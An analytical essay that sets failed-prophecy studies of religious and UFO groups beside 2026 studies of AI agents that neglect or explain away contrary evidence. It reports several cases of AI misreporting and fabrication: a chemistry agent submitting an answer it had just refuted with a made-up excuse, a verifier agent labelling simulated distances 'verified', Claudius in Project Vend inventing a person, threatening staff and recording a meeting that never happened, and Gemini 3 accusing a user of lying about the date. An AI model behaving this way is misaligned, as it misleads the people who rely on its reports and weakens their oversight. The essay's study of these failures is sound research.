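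Martin's remark that she never expected a physical pickup is hard to accept, because she had told her followers to rush outside to meet the saucers. She may have wanted to avoid looking foolish. Changing what she said she had predicted left no failure to explain, but it was still a retreat from the original claim, and the rest of her life supports Kelly's view that she abandoned it. Within two years she was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Her later followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes, none of which defends the flood prediction or the Christmas message.

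Some objections to Kelly concern which belief should count. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow and that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs had deepened after the failure. Kelly anticipated this objection in the article, noting that the psychologists never argued that members of a Christian sect should have given up Christianity when the sect's prediction failed. By the same standard, continued belief in UFOs does not show continued belief in the flood.

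That is a fair answer about the flood, but Martin and the Laugheads later studied alien psychic messages in Latin America, so they kept relying on the source of the false prediction. An agent could similarly concede that one test had failed but keep trusting the diagnosis that had led it to expect a pass. Gulyas also doubts that flaws in this one study weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance much, since separate laboratory research also supports it.

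*The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), an article on modern UFO groups and the oracles in Herodotus, takes the believers' side of this distinction further. It argues that events can refute only a specific expectation, which rests on one interpretation of a prophecy, and never the prophecy itself. This is the Duhem-Quine problem again, with the interpretation as the auxiliary assumption. The argument describes how believers reason, but if no event can count against a prophecy, people can't use it to decide what to do, such as whether to move to higher ground.

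### Other groups, other outcomes

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to repeat the finding in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal group, the Church of the True Word, whose prophet, Mrs. Shepard, seemed to have predicted a nuclear war. About 135 believers entered fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. When they came out, Mrs. Shepard asked whether they had won a victory, and they said yes. They decided that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world. According to Melton, they also reviewed the recorded prophecies and found that none had predicted an imminent attack. The believers made no effort to recruit, although they had many chances.

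Kelly cites the study of the True Word group as a case in which failure produced neither enduring conviction nor recruiting. But Melton and *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) both report that the members' faith stayed firm, so the group is evidence against only the recruiting prediction.

Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins observed a failed prophecy firsthand. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith. He predicted that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. The researchers judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions: members had built shelters they could not afford, some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, and the prediction had undeniably failed.

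In the shelter where one researcher waited, people did small jobs as the moment passed, and few said anything about it. About two-thirds had left by midnight. Jensen reset the date to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May. He compared himself to Noah, who he said had also been wrong the first time. He claimed that worldwide press coverage had fulfilled a verse in Revelation about an angel pouring a bowl into the air. He also repeated a caller's story that the Soviet Union had launched an armed satellite at exactly the predicted moment. Most members liked the comparison with Noah and doubted the satellite story. Some who had earlier presented themselves as true believers now insisted that they had always been sceptical, much as Martin had.

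Recruiting had been central to the sect, but it almost stopped. Jensen brought a box of books to the first meeting after the failure and told his followers to teach as they never had before, but nobody took a book. About 80 people had attended the gathering on the eve of the predicted war. Thirty-six came to the first gathering afterwards, and 11 came on 27 September. Attendance exaggerates the loss of faith, because some of the 80 were friends and relatives who knew little about Jensen. After six months the researchers counted only four defectors in Missoula. Losses were much worse elsewhere. Everyone in the Arkansas group left, as did most believers in Colorado and Wyoming.

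Balch and colleagues explain the difference between the three groups by what happened in the first hours. Martin's followers were together in one house and soon had an official explanation. The True Word leaders could speak to every shelter by intercom. Jensen's followers were spread over four states with no plan for keeping in touch, and the Missoula believers did not meet for more than two weeks. The idea is plausible, but the researchers fitted it to three cases after the event. They also largely accepted the 1956 account of Martin's group, and Kelly's evidence suggests that Riecken influenced her quick explanation.

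Jensen's sect then provided an unusually long record of failure. Between 1979 and 1995, Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, set 20 dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, sort the leaders' explanations into seven types:

- the prediction came true spiritually;
- it came true physically, but in an unexpected way;
- the leaders had miscalculated the date;
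- it was a fallible human prediction and not a prophecy from God;
- the leaders had a duty to warn people even if they were unsure;
- God had granted a reprieve;
- it was a test of faith.

Chase reinterpreted one failed prediction to make it look like a success. He had predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. The following February, terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center. Chase found a biblical phrase about "a season and a time", took a season to be three months, and announced that he had been right to the second. In October 1994, after several more failures, he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

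The two leaders behaved as Festinger's theory predicts, sending out more press releases after each failure and urging their followers to recruit. The ordinary members did not, and after 1980 they made few preparations and began to excuse failures in advance. Before the 1986 date, for example, they suggested that God might be testing them or that Jensen was only human. By the 1990s a failed date hardly disturbed them, and one senior member said, "I think we're immune to it now." They still said they believed in Jensen's mission, but the predictions no longer affected what most of them did.

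The Jehovah's Witnesses have also survived several failed prophecies. Kelly cites a 1970 study by Joseph Zygmunt and a 1989 study by Richard Singelenberg of Dutch Witnesses after an expectation about 1975 failed. Both found that failed prophecies harmed recruiting. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that the Witnesses don't regard prophecy as a prediction that might fail, and traces how their leaders recalculated the chronology over several periods.

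| Group | How believers explained the failure | Belief afterwards | Recruiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's group, 1954 | The group's light had saved the world | Lasted at least some days; later record disputed | More contact with the press; overall increase doubtful |
| Church of the True Word | God was testing them and warning others | Firm among those studied | No effort to recruit |
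| Universal Link, 1967 | The event was spiritual | Continued among the members Melton quotes | No noticeable increase |
| Jensen's sect, 1980 | Noah had been wrong at first too | Shaken in Missoula; mostly lost elsewhere | Almost stopped |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Leaders revised the chronology | The movement survived | Fell or suffered |

Stone (2009) complains in *Prophecy and Dissonance* that scholars have reduced Festinger's theory to a single test, whether believers recruit more after a failure. The complaint is reasonable, since the True Word group is a good example of belief surviving a failed prophecy but would not pass that test. But increased recruiting was the most surprising part of the 1956 prediction, and none of the later groups in the table showed it among ordinary members.

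### Do groups usually survive?

Melton rejected the recruiting claim in 1985 but argued that groups normally survive a failed prophecy. He saw a prediction as only one part of a religious group's life, along with a wider set of beliefs, rituals and friendships. Members repair the belief through spiritualization. They also engage in reaffirmation, which means gathering, praying and encouraging one another until they feel the group is sound again.

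Melton's main illustration is the standard example of reinterpretation, the Millerites. These Americans expected Christ to return in 1844. After waiting all night in Port Gibson, New York, a farmer named Hiram Edson set out to comfort other believers. On the way he concluded that Christ had entered a new part of a heavenly temple on the appointed day, instead of leaving it to come to Earth. Seventh-day Adventists adopted this explanation. But William Miller, whose calculations had started the movement and who perhaps had the most to lose, told his followers, "I confess my error".

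Lorne Dawson reviewed the research in 1999 and also concluded that many groups survive, although he warned against relying on Martin's group. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), another article by Kelly, argues that this literature suffers from survivorship bias. A researcher can ask a surviving church how it coped with a failed prophecy a century ago, but a group that collapsed in a week may leave nobody to interview.

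Kelly also accuses Melton and Dawson of misreading their own cases. Of the five groups Melton used as examples of survival, Kelly reports that two fell apart immediately, one lost many members and one can't be verified either way. Dawson counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor even though it was defunct according to his own source. Both also counted Martin's group as a survivor.

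Kelly finds that the most common outcome in the published case studies is that the group ends. Groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible survive more often than groups that rely on a leader's private revelations. That would fit the Millerites and the Witnesses, whose members could blame an interpretation and keep the text. Jensen's followers in Missoula also fell back on older Baha'i teachings. These counts don't give a survival rate, because scholars choose cases that are dramatic or easy to reach. The bias Kelly identifies makes survival look too common, but nobody knows by how much.

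### Which findings can support a comparison with agents

Reinterpretation after a failed prediction is well documented. It occurred in all five groups, sometimes within minutes. The evidence for it doesn't depend on the disputed parts of the 1956 book, because Melton and Balch and colleagues describe it in groups that Festinger's team never entered. It took forms that a reader could also look for in an agent's trajectory: a series of different excuses for the same claim, an excuse prepared before the result arrives, and a revised memory of what the prediction was. Not everyone reinterpreted the failure, though. Miller admitted his mistake, and many followers went home.

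Public explanations also may not reflect what people believe. Balch and colleagues describe the leaders' explanations as ways of saving face, and Jensen later admitted he had been "grasping at straws" when he set the third date in May 1980.

The evidence for lasting belief is much more mixed. Belief stayed firm in the True Word group and faded in Jensen's outlying branches, while his later followers' belief in the dates became mostly nominal. The claim that failure makes people recruit harder has little support outside the behaviour of two leaders in Montana. The field studies have not established that people generally redouble their efforts after a failure, so researchers can't use such a tendency to explain why an agent grows more insistent after a failed test.

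## How often agents fail to act on contrary evidence

Unlike the psychologists who joined Dorothy Martin's group, researchers who study agents have the full trajectory, so they can count how often an agent used a result. Several studies did this in 2026, and all found that agents often leave evidence unused. But the studies measured different things, and none gives a single rate for how often agents ignore evidence against their working narrative.

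### Turning an investigation into a graph

In the largest study, Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science. Four areas had a known procedure to follow, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required the agent to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, finding which metals are dissolved in a solution, and inferring the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesize a molecule, fell in between. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning along with its tool calls. The other scaffold simply passes structured tool calls back and forth.

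To study the reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of about 620 ReAct runs in two passes. In the first pass, it marked each message as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment about a result, or a commitment to an answer. In the second, it drew arrows between these items to show, for example, which hypothesis a test addressed, which claim a result supported or contradicted, and where one hypothesis replaced another. Software then searched the finished graph for particular patterns.

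Suppose an agent thinks a solution contains silver, adds chloride to check, and sees no precipitate. If it writes "so it isn't silver, perhaps it's copper", the graph gets one arrow showing that the result contradicts the silver hypothesis and another from silver to copper. The study calls this refutation-driven belief revision. If the agent instead moves on to a flame test and never uses the chloride result, no arrow leads out of that result, and the run counts as a case of evidence non-uptake.

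| Pattern found in the run | All labelled runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence left unused | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Contradiction left unrepaired | – | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Agents applied several independent tests to one hypothesis in only 7% of runs. They left evidence unused in 82% of workflow runs, 66% of synthesis-planning runs and 60% of hypothesis-driven runs.

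### What the 68% measures

A run counts towards the 68% if the agent left at least one result unused. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports the figure correctly, as the share of tasks in which agents ignored evidence "at least once". A more thorough agent can look worse on this measure, because each result it collects is another it might leave unused. If an agent had a 5% chance of leaving each result unused, independently of the others, it would leave at least one of 22 results unused 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make more tool calls than the other models and had the highest rate of unused evidence, although it also revised its hypotheses most often. GPT-OSS-120B had by far the lowest rate of unused evidence and revised its hypotheses least.

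The unused evidence also doesn't have to contradict anything, because the labelling rules count every tool output as evidence, including a list of files or a message confirming that a file was saved. A chemist's notebook labelled the same way would contain many results that the chemist never mentioned again. This may be why the rate of unused evidence was highest in workflow tasks, where the agents performed best.

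Claude's instructions raise the count of ignored evidence further. The researchers told Claude to omit any link it was unsure about, which is a sensible way to avoid inventing connections, but the software counts a missing link as neglect. An agent that used a result without saying so could easily be counted as ignoring it, and a revision that the agent did not spell out could go unrecorded.

The validation doesn't establish how often this happened. Three experts checked the labels on 25 runs and agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time. They appear to have judged whether each label and arrow Claude produced was correct, so their agreement is good evidence that the arrows in the graph belong there but reveals little about arrows Claude left out.

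Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.067, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agree perfectly. Kappa tends to be low when almost every item falls into one category, and here the experts accepted nearly all the labels. The low value shows that the experts seldom objected to the same labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are bad. The researchers prefer an adjusted version of kappa, which came to 0.853. With two categories, the adjusted version is just twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond the 92.6% agreement rate.

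The rates of refutation-driven revision in the study's appendix are also inconsistent. They are 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o in the text, but 41% and 21% in the table. The table is probably right, because its three columns average 25%, close to the 26% in the main results.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these patterns persist across scaffolds and come from the underlying model. The scaffold made little difference to whether agents succeeded. But the researchers labelled only ReAct runs for this analysis, so they didn't measure how often agents in the other scaffold neglected evidence.

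### Did the agent need to change its mind?

An agent that never updates its hypothesis may have been right from the start. For example, an agent that correctly guesses that a solution contains silver has nothing to revise when a white precipitate appears. Some workflow tasks barely require a hypothesis. The 71% of runs without an update therefore include both agents that kept a hypothesis despite contrary evidence and agents that were correct, and the published rates don't separate the two.

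The 26% figure has a similar problem. It is the share of all labelled runs in which agents used contradictory evidence to change their output, and those runs include ones in which nothing contradicted the agent. Science News reports that agents did this "only 26 percent of the time", which wrongly suggests that they met contradictory evidence and ignored it in the other 74% of cases.

A better rate would cover only the runs in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis, and the per-model figures allow a rough estimate of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after refutation in 41% of runs and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23%. If no run did both, 64% of runs contained a contradiction, and the agent left one unrepaired in about 36% of those. If some runs did both, the share is higher. The same calculation gives at least 53% for GPT-4o and 38% for GPT-OSS-120B. These lower limits are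 not firm, because an agent can also resolve a contradiction by proposing a rival hypothesis without dropping the first one, and Claude may have missed some contradictions. But they suggest that agents often, though not always, failed to repair contradictions.

N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, put this more strongly to Science News, saying that even when the evidence clearly counts against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan." The agents sometimes did this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in two out of five runs.

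### Newer models

Later models have superseded all three models in the study. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on models from late 2026. GPT-OSS-120B is already a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in text before answering, so Science News is not quite right that it remains to be seen how agents built on such models would perform on the benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B had a low rate of unused evidence, but this is weak evidence in favor of reasoning models because it also produced malformed responses in 41% of runs.

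The closest follow-up, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (November 2026), mainly uses investigations in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran experiments on an organism and then committed to a diagnosis. The researchers took one investigation for each of 43 organisms where the evidence could decide between the diagnosis and an alternative. (One of the 43 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6.) They cut each record just before the agent committed to a diagnosis, typically after 22 experiments, and gave the same records to seven models.

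The researchers then varied what each model saw. In the easiest version, it read a single experiment. In the next, it also had a working hypothesis to defend or update. In the hardest, it read the whole log, and the researchers withdrew supporting information in stages. They report that agents usually encounter evidence that would distinguish the rival explanations but often fail to act on it. This extends the evidence of the problem to models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not to the newest. Because the tasks and the measure differ, the results can't show whether the rates from April have risen or fallen.

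### Contrary evidence in failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues checked the records of the 95 failed multi-agent runs in their study for evidence that contradicted the mistaken belief or action and appeared before the failure became visible. They found such evidence in 68 runs (72%), and in 32 of those it was already there when the agent made the mistake.

| What happened to the contrary evidence | Runs |
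|---|---|
| No agent mentioned it, though an agent had received it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 1 |

The odd run out was presumably one in which no agent saw the evidence, since the labelling scheme had a category for that.

Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and in 14 others an agent expressed a doubt that nobody followed up on. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false belief or other faulty information, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a museum lists its ticket prices online might switch from searching the museum's home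 page to searching its archive. It would seem to have adapted while still searching for a page that doesn't exist.

Like the study's other figures, these counts rely on Claude's unchecked labels. Claude read each run to the end before labelling it, and hindsight makes a line that contradicts the agent's belief easier to spot. The scheme also didn't grade how strong each contradiction was, so a colleague's silence and a message header with the wrong name could both count.

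Some agents also never had a chance to recover. In 55% of the runs from one system, Magentic-One, a content filter at the model provider blocked a request and stopped the agent that was directing the others, and the scaffold then supplied a final answer that no agent had written. Some of these agents might have used the evidence if they had been able to continue. Magentic-One runs were also much longer than those from the other main system, CaptainAgent, which gave contrary evidence more time to appear. It appeared in 90% of Magentic-One runs and 64% of CaptainAgent runs.

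### Why failed runs can't give the overall rate

Agents failed to act on contrary evidence in 60 of the 68 failed runs that contained it (88%). The rate across all runs is probably lower, because an agent that acts on the evidence may well succeed, and this sample excludes successful runs.

Collections of failed runs can overstate how often agents ignore contrary evidence. Suppose such evidence appears in 1,000 runs. Agents ignore it in 200, all of which fail, and act on it in the other 800, of which 25 fail for some other reason. Agents have then ignored the evidence in 20% of all runs but in 89% of the 225 failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such collections help with diagnosing known failures but don't show how often failures occur.

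A comparison with successful runs is therefore important, and there is one for debates between agents. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of open-weight models answer questions and write code. In the usual format, each agent answered alone, then saw the others' answers and explanations and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. The researchers used language models to classify the errors in 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended with a wrong answer. A debate could have several errors. Three people also annotated each of 200 debates, and the models' labels scored 0.84 on F1 against their agreed labels. F1 penalizes both missed and spurious labels and has a maximum of 1.

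In 62.1% of the failed debates, agents kept a wrong interpretation after a correction or a competing interpretation had appeared. They ignored a useful correction, contradiction or test result in 15.4% of the failed debates. In 9.3%, they ignored or failed to share a result from a tool or source. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

Pitre and colleagues then looked at 500 debates that had ended correctly. Errors in using tools and evidence, including failures to find the right evidence, were about as common in these debates (39%) as in the failed ones (38%). So if a failed run neglected evidence, that is weak grounds for thinking the neglect caused the failure. Persistent wrong interpretations appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of comparable failures, but that gap is partly built into the definition, since a group that keeps a wrong interpretation to the end will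 rarely get the right answer. The labelling instructions also differed. Those for failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while those for successes left out the outcome and allowed the labeller to report no errors.

The debates also provide some failure rates, because they count successes as well as failures. The majority was wrong at the start in about 61% of debates, and in two-thirds of those the final answer was still wrong. When a minority began with the right answer, the group overrode it more than twice as often as it went on to answer correctly. However, the majority was usually rejecting another agent's opinion, which is weaker evidence than a failed test. The agents were also fairly small models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters.

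Even a correct result can rest on reasoning that the evidence doesn't support. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known method for telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 8 of the attempts, the agent's result looked right, but its reasoning was incorrect and failed when conditions changed. This happened in 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two other models combined, which are too few attempts to compare the models.

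### Neglect and reinterpretation

The best available data on whether agents overlook contrary evidence or explain it away come from the 60 failed runs in which they did nothing about it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs (68%) and acknowledged it in 19 (32%). The 19 include agents that noted a problem and carried on, as well as any that reinterpreted the evidence to fit their narrative, and the published counts don't separate the two. Open reinterpretation therefore accounts for at most about a third of the inaction in this sample and may account for much less.

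The results from the scientific agents support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o left evidence unused in roughly four runs out of five but left a contradiction unrepaired in only about one in four. The comparison is loose because the first figure includes many unimportant results. Ríos-García and colleagues also counted runs in which an agent held its hypothesis fixed and kept adjusting its tests, which they compare to ad hoc rescue. This happened in 13% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17% with GPT-4o and 4% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those adjustments may have been justified, since a faulty test needs fixing.

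In 300 of the debate failures, agents ignored or failed to share a tool or evidence result, while in only 14 they misread one. Misreading differs from reinterpretation, in which an agent reads a result correctly but invents a reason to discount it. Such cases are probably among the nearly 2,000 debates in which a wrong interpretation survived a correction.

Neglect therefore seems to be the larger problem, but all these counts depend on what agents wrote down. An agent that doesn't mention a result may have missed it, or may have discounted it for a reason it didn't log, so some of the 41 silent runs could be cases of reinterpretation. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure what the agent believes just before and just after it receives the result, which they can do in an experiment but rarely from an old transcript.

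## What individual transcripts show and whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Each of these counts reduces a run of many messages to one or two labels, and reading the messages sometimes changes the verdict. It also raises the harder question of whether the reason an agent writes down for setting evidence aside is its real reason.

### A folder, a molecule and some gyms

Ríos-García and colleagues published an example run for each main kind of reasoning failure they found. In their example of a fixed belief, a GPT-4o agent was simulating silicon with LAMMPS, a program that needs a file describing the forces between atoms. The agent listed the contents of a folder and found an entry called SW. It mistook this subfolder for the file and put it in its script. After three errors and rewrites, the program stopped because all eight atoms had vanished from the simulation. The agent wrote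 that the cause might be "rapid heating rate or insufficient equilibration" and said it would adjust both.

The researchers say the agent blamed the heating rate and never revised its mistake about the folder. But the script that lost the atoms used Si.sw, a file inside the SW folder, so the agent had apparently corrected the path by then without writing that it had been wrong. It was also reasonable to suspect the heating rate, because atoms that move too violently can leave the simulated region, and slower heating would test the idea. The agent didn't change its written explanation in the remaining 15 messages, so it may have held on to a poor guess for too long, but the run is weak evidence that it was protecting its first mistake.

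The chemistry example is much stronger. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had to identify a molecule from its spectra, and its candidate was an isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group contains two methyl groups with three hydrogens each. The agent simulated the candidate's spectrum and got a signal from six hydrogens at position 1.46, but the real spectrum had a signal from only three, at 1.43. The agent correctly concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that "Simulations are approximations and can have errors".

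An imprecise simulation could explain the difference between 1.46 and 1.43, but not the difference between six hydrogens and three, because a chemist can count the hydrogens in an isopropyl group without simulating anything. The agent also listed a signal split into four peaks as one of four pieces of evidence for its answer, but this signal counts against that answer. Four peaks normally come from a hydrogen with three neighbouring hydrogens, and the matching hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six.

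This is a clear case of reinterpretation. The agent understood the contrary evidence well enough to reject its own hypothesis, then blamed an auxiliary assumption that could not account for the mismatch. Submitting the answer ended the episode, so the agent never tested this excuse. It probably had time to, since agents in the study could make 20 to 40 model calls per task and this one seems to have made about ten.

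In one of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, a verifier, an agent whose job was to check other agents' work, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. The note contradicted the group's working narrative, which was that it had checked these gyms. As far as the paper reports, the verifier didn't argue that simulated distances were good enough or offer any other excuse, and its report ended the discussion. Anyone who received only the word "verified" could not have known that the distances weren't real measurements.

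Knowing that a verifier failed also doesn't tell us what it should have checked. Wang, Wen and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, whose original faults ranged from invented facts to garbled task descriptions. To catch an invented distance, an agent needs to check where the number came from, but to catch a garbled task description, it needs to reread the user's request.

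### The agent that decided it had hallucinated

The AI Village is an ongoing experiment in which several language models each use a virtual computer and work together towards a goal. In November 2025, the goal was to start blogs on Substack. Claude Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November and published a post the next day about the group's struggles with some software.

That evening a reader commented on the post to ask whether Opus 4.5's training to follow instructions made it too "gullible" for long tasks. The reader gave two examples. The agents had spent much of the week fixing software from an old project, apparently because one of them, o3, had drawn the others into helping. And a stranger had told Opus 4.5 that it was vital to remember two lines of Yeats, and it had saved them in its memory file.

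On the morning of 27 November, Opus 4.5 replied to the comment and told the other agents that it had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mistook the comment for one on its own blog. It searched its four posts, found nothing, and announced at 10:54 that the comment didn't appear to exist on any of them. It called this the day's fourth "false completion", meaning a task an agent reports as done but never did. In the same announcement, it repeated Opus 4.5's statement that the comment was on the software post, which was on Opus 4.5's blog.

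At 10:57, Opus 4.5 warned the group that its reply might have been a hallucination. A minute later it spotted the flaw in Sonnet 4.5's report, pointing out that the comment would be on its own post. It sensibly checked anyway. Substack showed a comment icon with a "1" beside it, and clicking the icon opened a blank reply form. Opus 4.5 concluded from the blank form that it had never replied. "This is a confirmed hallucination / false completion!" it wrote. It alerted the other agents and answered the comment again.

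When Opus 4.5 tried to view the new reply, it realized that it had misunderstood the screen. It opened the post's main page and found that it had replied twice. Despite this, it then published a post called "The Gullibility Problem", in which it again claimed that it had hallucinated the first reply. It also mentioned there that "an earlier version of me" had replied 34 minutes before the second reply, but concluded only that the belief in a hallucination had been "incomplete".

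The episode ended when a reader named Ashika told Opus 4.5 that it had not hallucinated. At 12:01, a little over an hour after its first warning, the model announced a "Major Correction" to the other agents.

Comparing how likely each observation was in the two possible cases shows where the reasoning went wrong.

| What Opus 4.5 learned | If it had replied | If it had not replied |
|---|---|---|
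| Sonnet 4.5 found no such comment on its own blog | Expected | Expected |
| Clicking the icon opened a blank reply form | Expected | Expected |
| The icon had a "1" beside it | Expected | Probably less likely |
| The post's page showed two replies, one of them 34 minutes older | Expected | Almost impossible |

The two observations that convinced Opus 4.5 were worthless as evidence. It had identified the problem with Sonnet 4.5's report before it checked the screen, but by then it was looking for a hallucination and treated an ambiguous screen as confirmation.

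Opus 4.5 did have some reason to distrust its memory. Earlier that morning it had answered several comments a second time because it had forgotten its first replies. Those mistakes made it more likely that it had forgotten another real reply, but they didn't suggest that it had imagined one.

Opus 4.5 protected a narrative that it was unreliable, although it had done the work correctly. Trusting its original report would have made it look better, so a desire to make its work look good can't explain this case. The narrative may have lasted partly because another agent had supplied it and Opus 4.5 had repeated it to the group, just as the presence of fellow believers perhaps helped beliefs last in Martin's living room.

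Opus 4.5's correction still missed part of what had happened. It said that it had published a post about hallucinating because it wrongly believed it had hallucinated. The reader who had asked about gullibility thought the real irony was that Opus 4.5 had believed Sonnet 4.5's mistaken report. A third model, Claude Opus 4.1, had confused itself with Opus 4.5 and written a post in response to the same comment.

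### April Fool's Day at the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that invented a second false account to get out of the first. For about a month, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers. People from the company Andon Labs restocked the shop.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. The next morning it said it would deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

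Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius's instructions already described it as "a digital agent" and explained that humans at Andon Labs could do physical work for it. Claudius responded to the objection by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it realized it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which the security team told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and stopped claiming to be a person.

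Claudius used the April Fool's story to explain away having claimed to be human, after which it could drop the claim. Its behaviour towards customers alone would have suggested a complete recovery. But its notes now contained a meeting that had never happened, and it needed those notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window.

Claudius had some reason to suspect a trick, because it had discovered that it was talking to people through Slack, a workplace chat service, although its instructions had said it was using email. But a small deception about the messaging system is poor evidence that someone had changed what it believed about being human. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

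Claudius also agreed with criticism more readily than it acted on it. An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, given that they made up "99% of your customers". Claudius called this an excellent point and eventually announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The simulation agent, by contrast, fixed its script without ever writing that it had been wrong. An observer therefore needs to look at both what an agent writes and what it does next to judge whether it has given up a belief.

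### The model that thought it was 2024

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025, and it insisted the year was 2024. In his account, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model dismissed several attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet access at first. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologized.

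There was good reason to doubt Gemini 3's account even before Karpathy offered any proof. Companies usually release models months after the training data ends, so a model whose data stops in 2024 is likely to be in use after that. Its explanation also made further proof from Karpathy useless, because if a user is lying about the date, any article or picture from that user may be fake. The faulty setting could similarly explain any number of failed tests. The search probably helped because its results didn't come from Karpathy.

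Other users have seen Gemini models doubt the date, including in reasoning that ordinary users may never open. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the writer of a nonfiction newsletter about AI describes asking the model for help with editing. The model's instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, but a summary of its reasoning showed that it decided to treat the material as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It could still edit the text, because improving flow and consistency didn't depend on whether the events were real.

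*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a similar case from 2026, in which a user asked Gemini who led the US Department of War and received a reasonable answer. But Gemini's reasoning included the claim that the news reports it was reading suggested "alternate reality or satire". Access to current information had ended Karpathy's argument, whereas here Gemini explained the information away and then relied on it anyway. Someone who read only the answer would not have seen this doubt about the sources.

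A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Google had caused this by training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to take control of a model. Such attacks often involve persuading a model that its situation is very strange, so some suspicion is useful. The guess is reasonable, but these accounts don't test it.

### Does the written reason explain the decision?

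Rationalization means giving a reason that supports a conclusion but did not produce it. For example, someone who chose a car for its colour might tell friends they chose it for its fuel economy. The car may be economical, and that may be a good reason to buy it, but it wasn't why they bought it. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful when it reflects what led to the output.

The chemistry agent's remark about simulation errors may give its real reason for keeping its structure, even though the reason is so poor that it looks like a rationalization. The agent may have mistakenly thought that a simulation error could explain the missing hydrogens. Or it may have been about to submit the structure anyway, perhaps because it had no better candidate, and added the remark to deal with an obvious objection. The transcript would look the same in either case.

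Researchers could test whether a stated reason is the real one by contradicting it and seeing whether the decision changes. They could return the agent to the moment before its final answer and add a note that the simulator always counts hydrogens correctly. If the agent usually gave up the structure, its doubts about the simulator probably influenced the decision. If it submitted the structure with a new excuse, the original excuse probably wasn't necessary for the decision.

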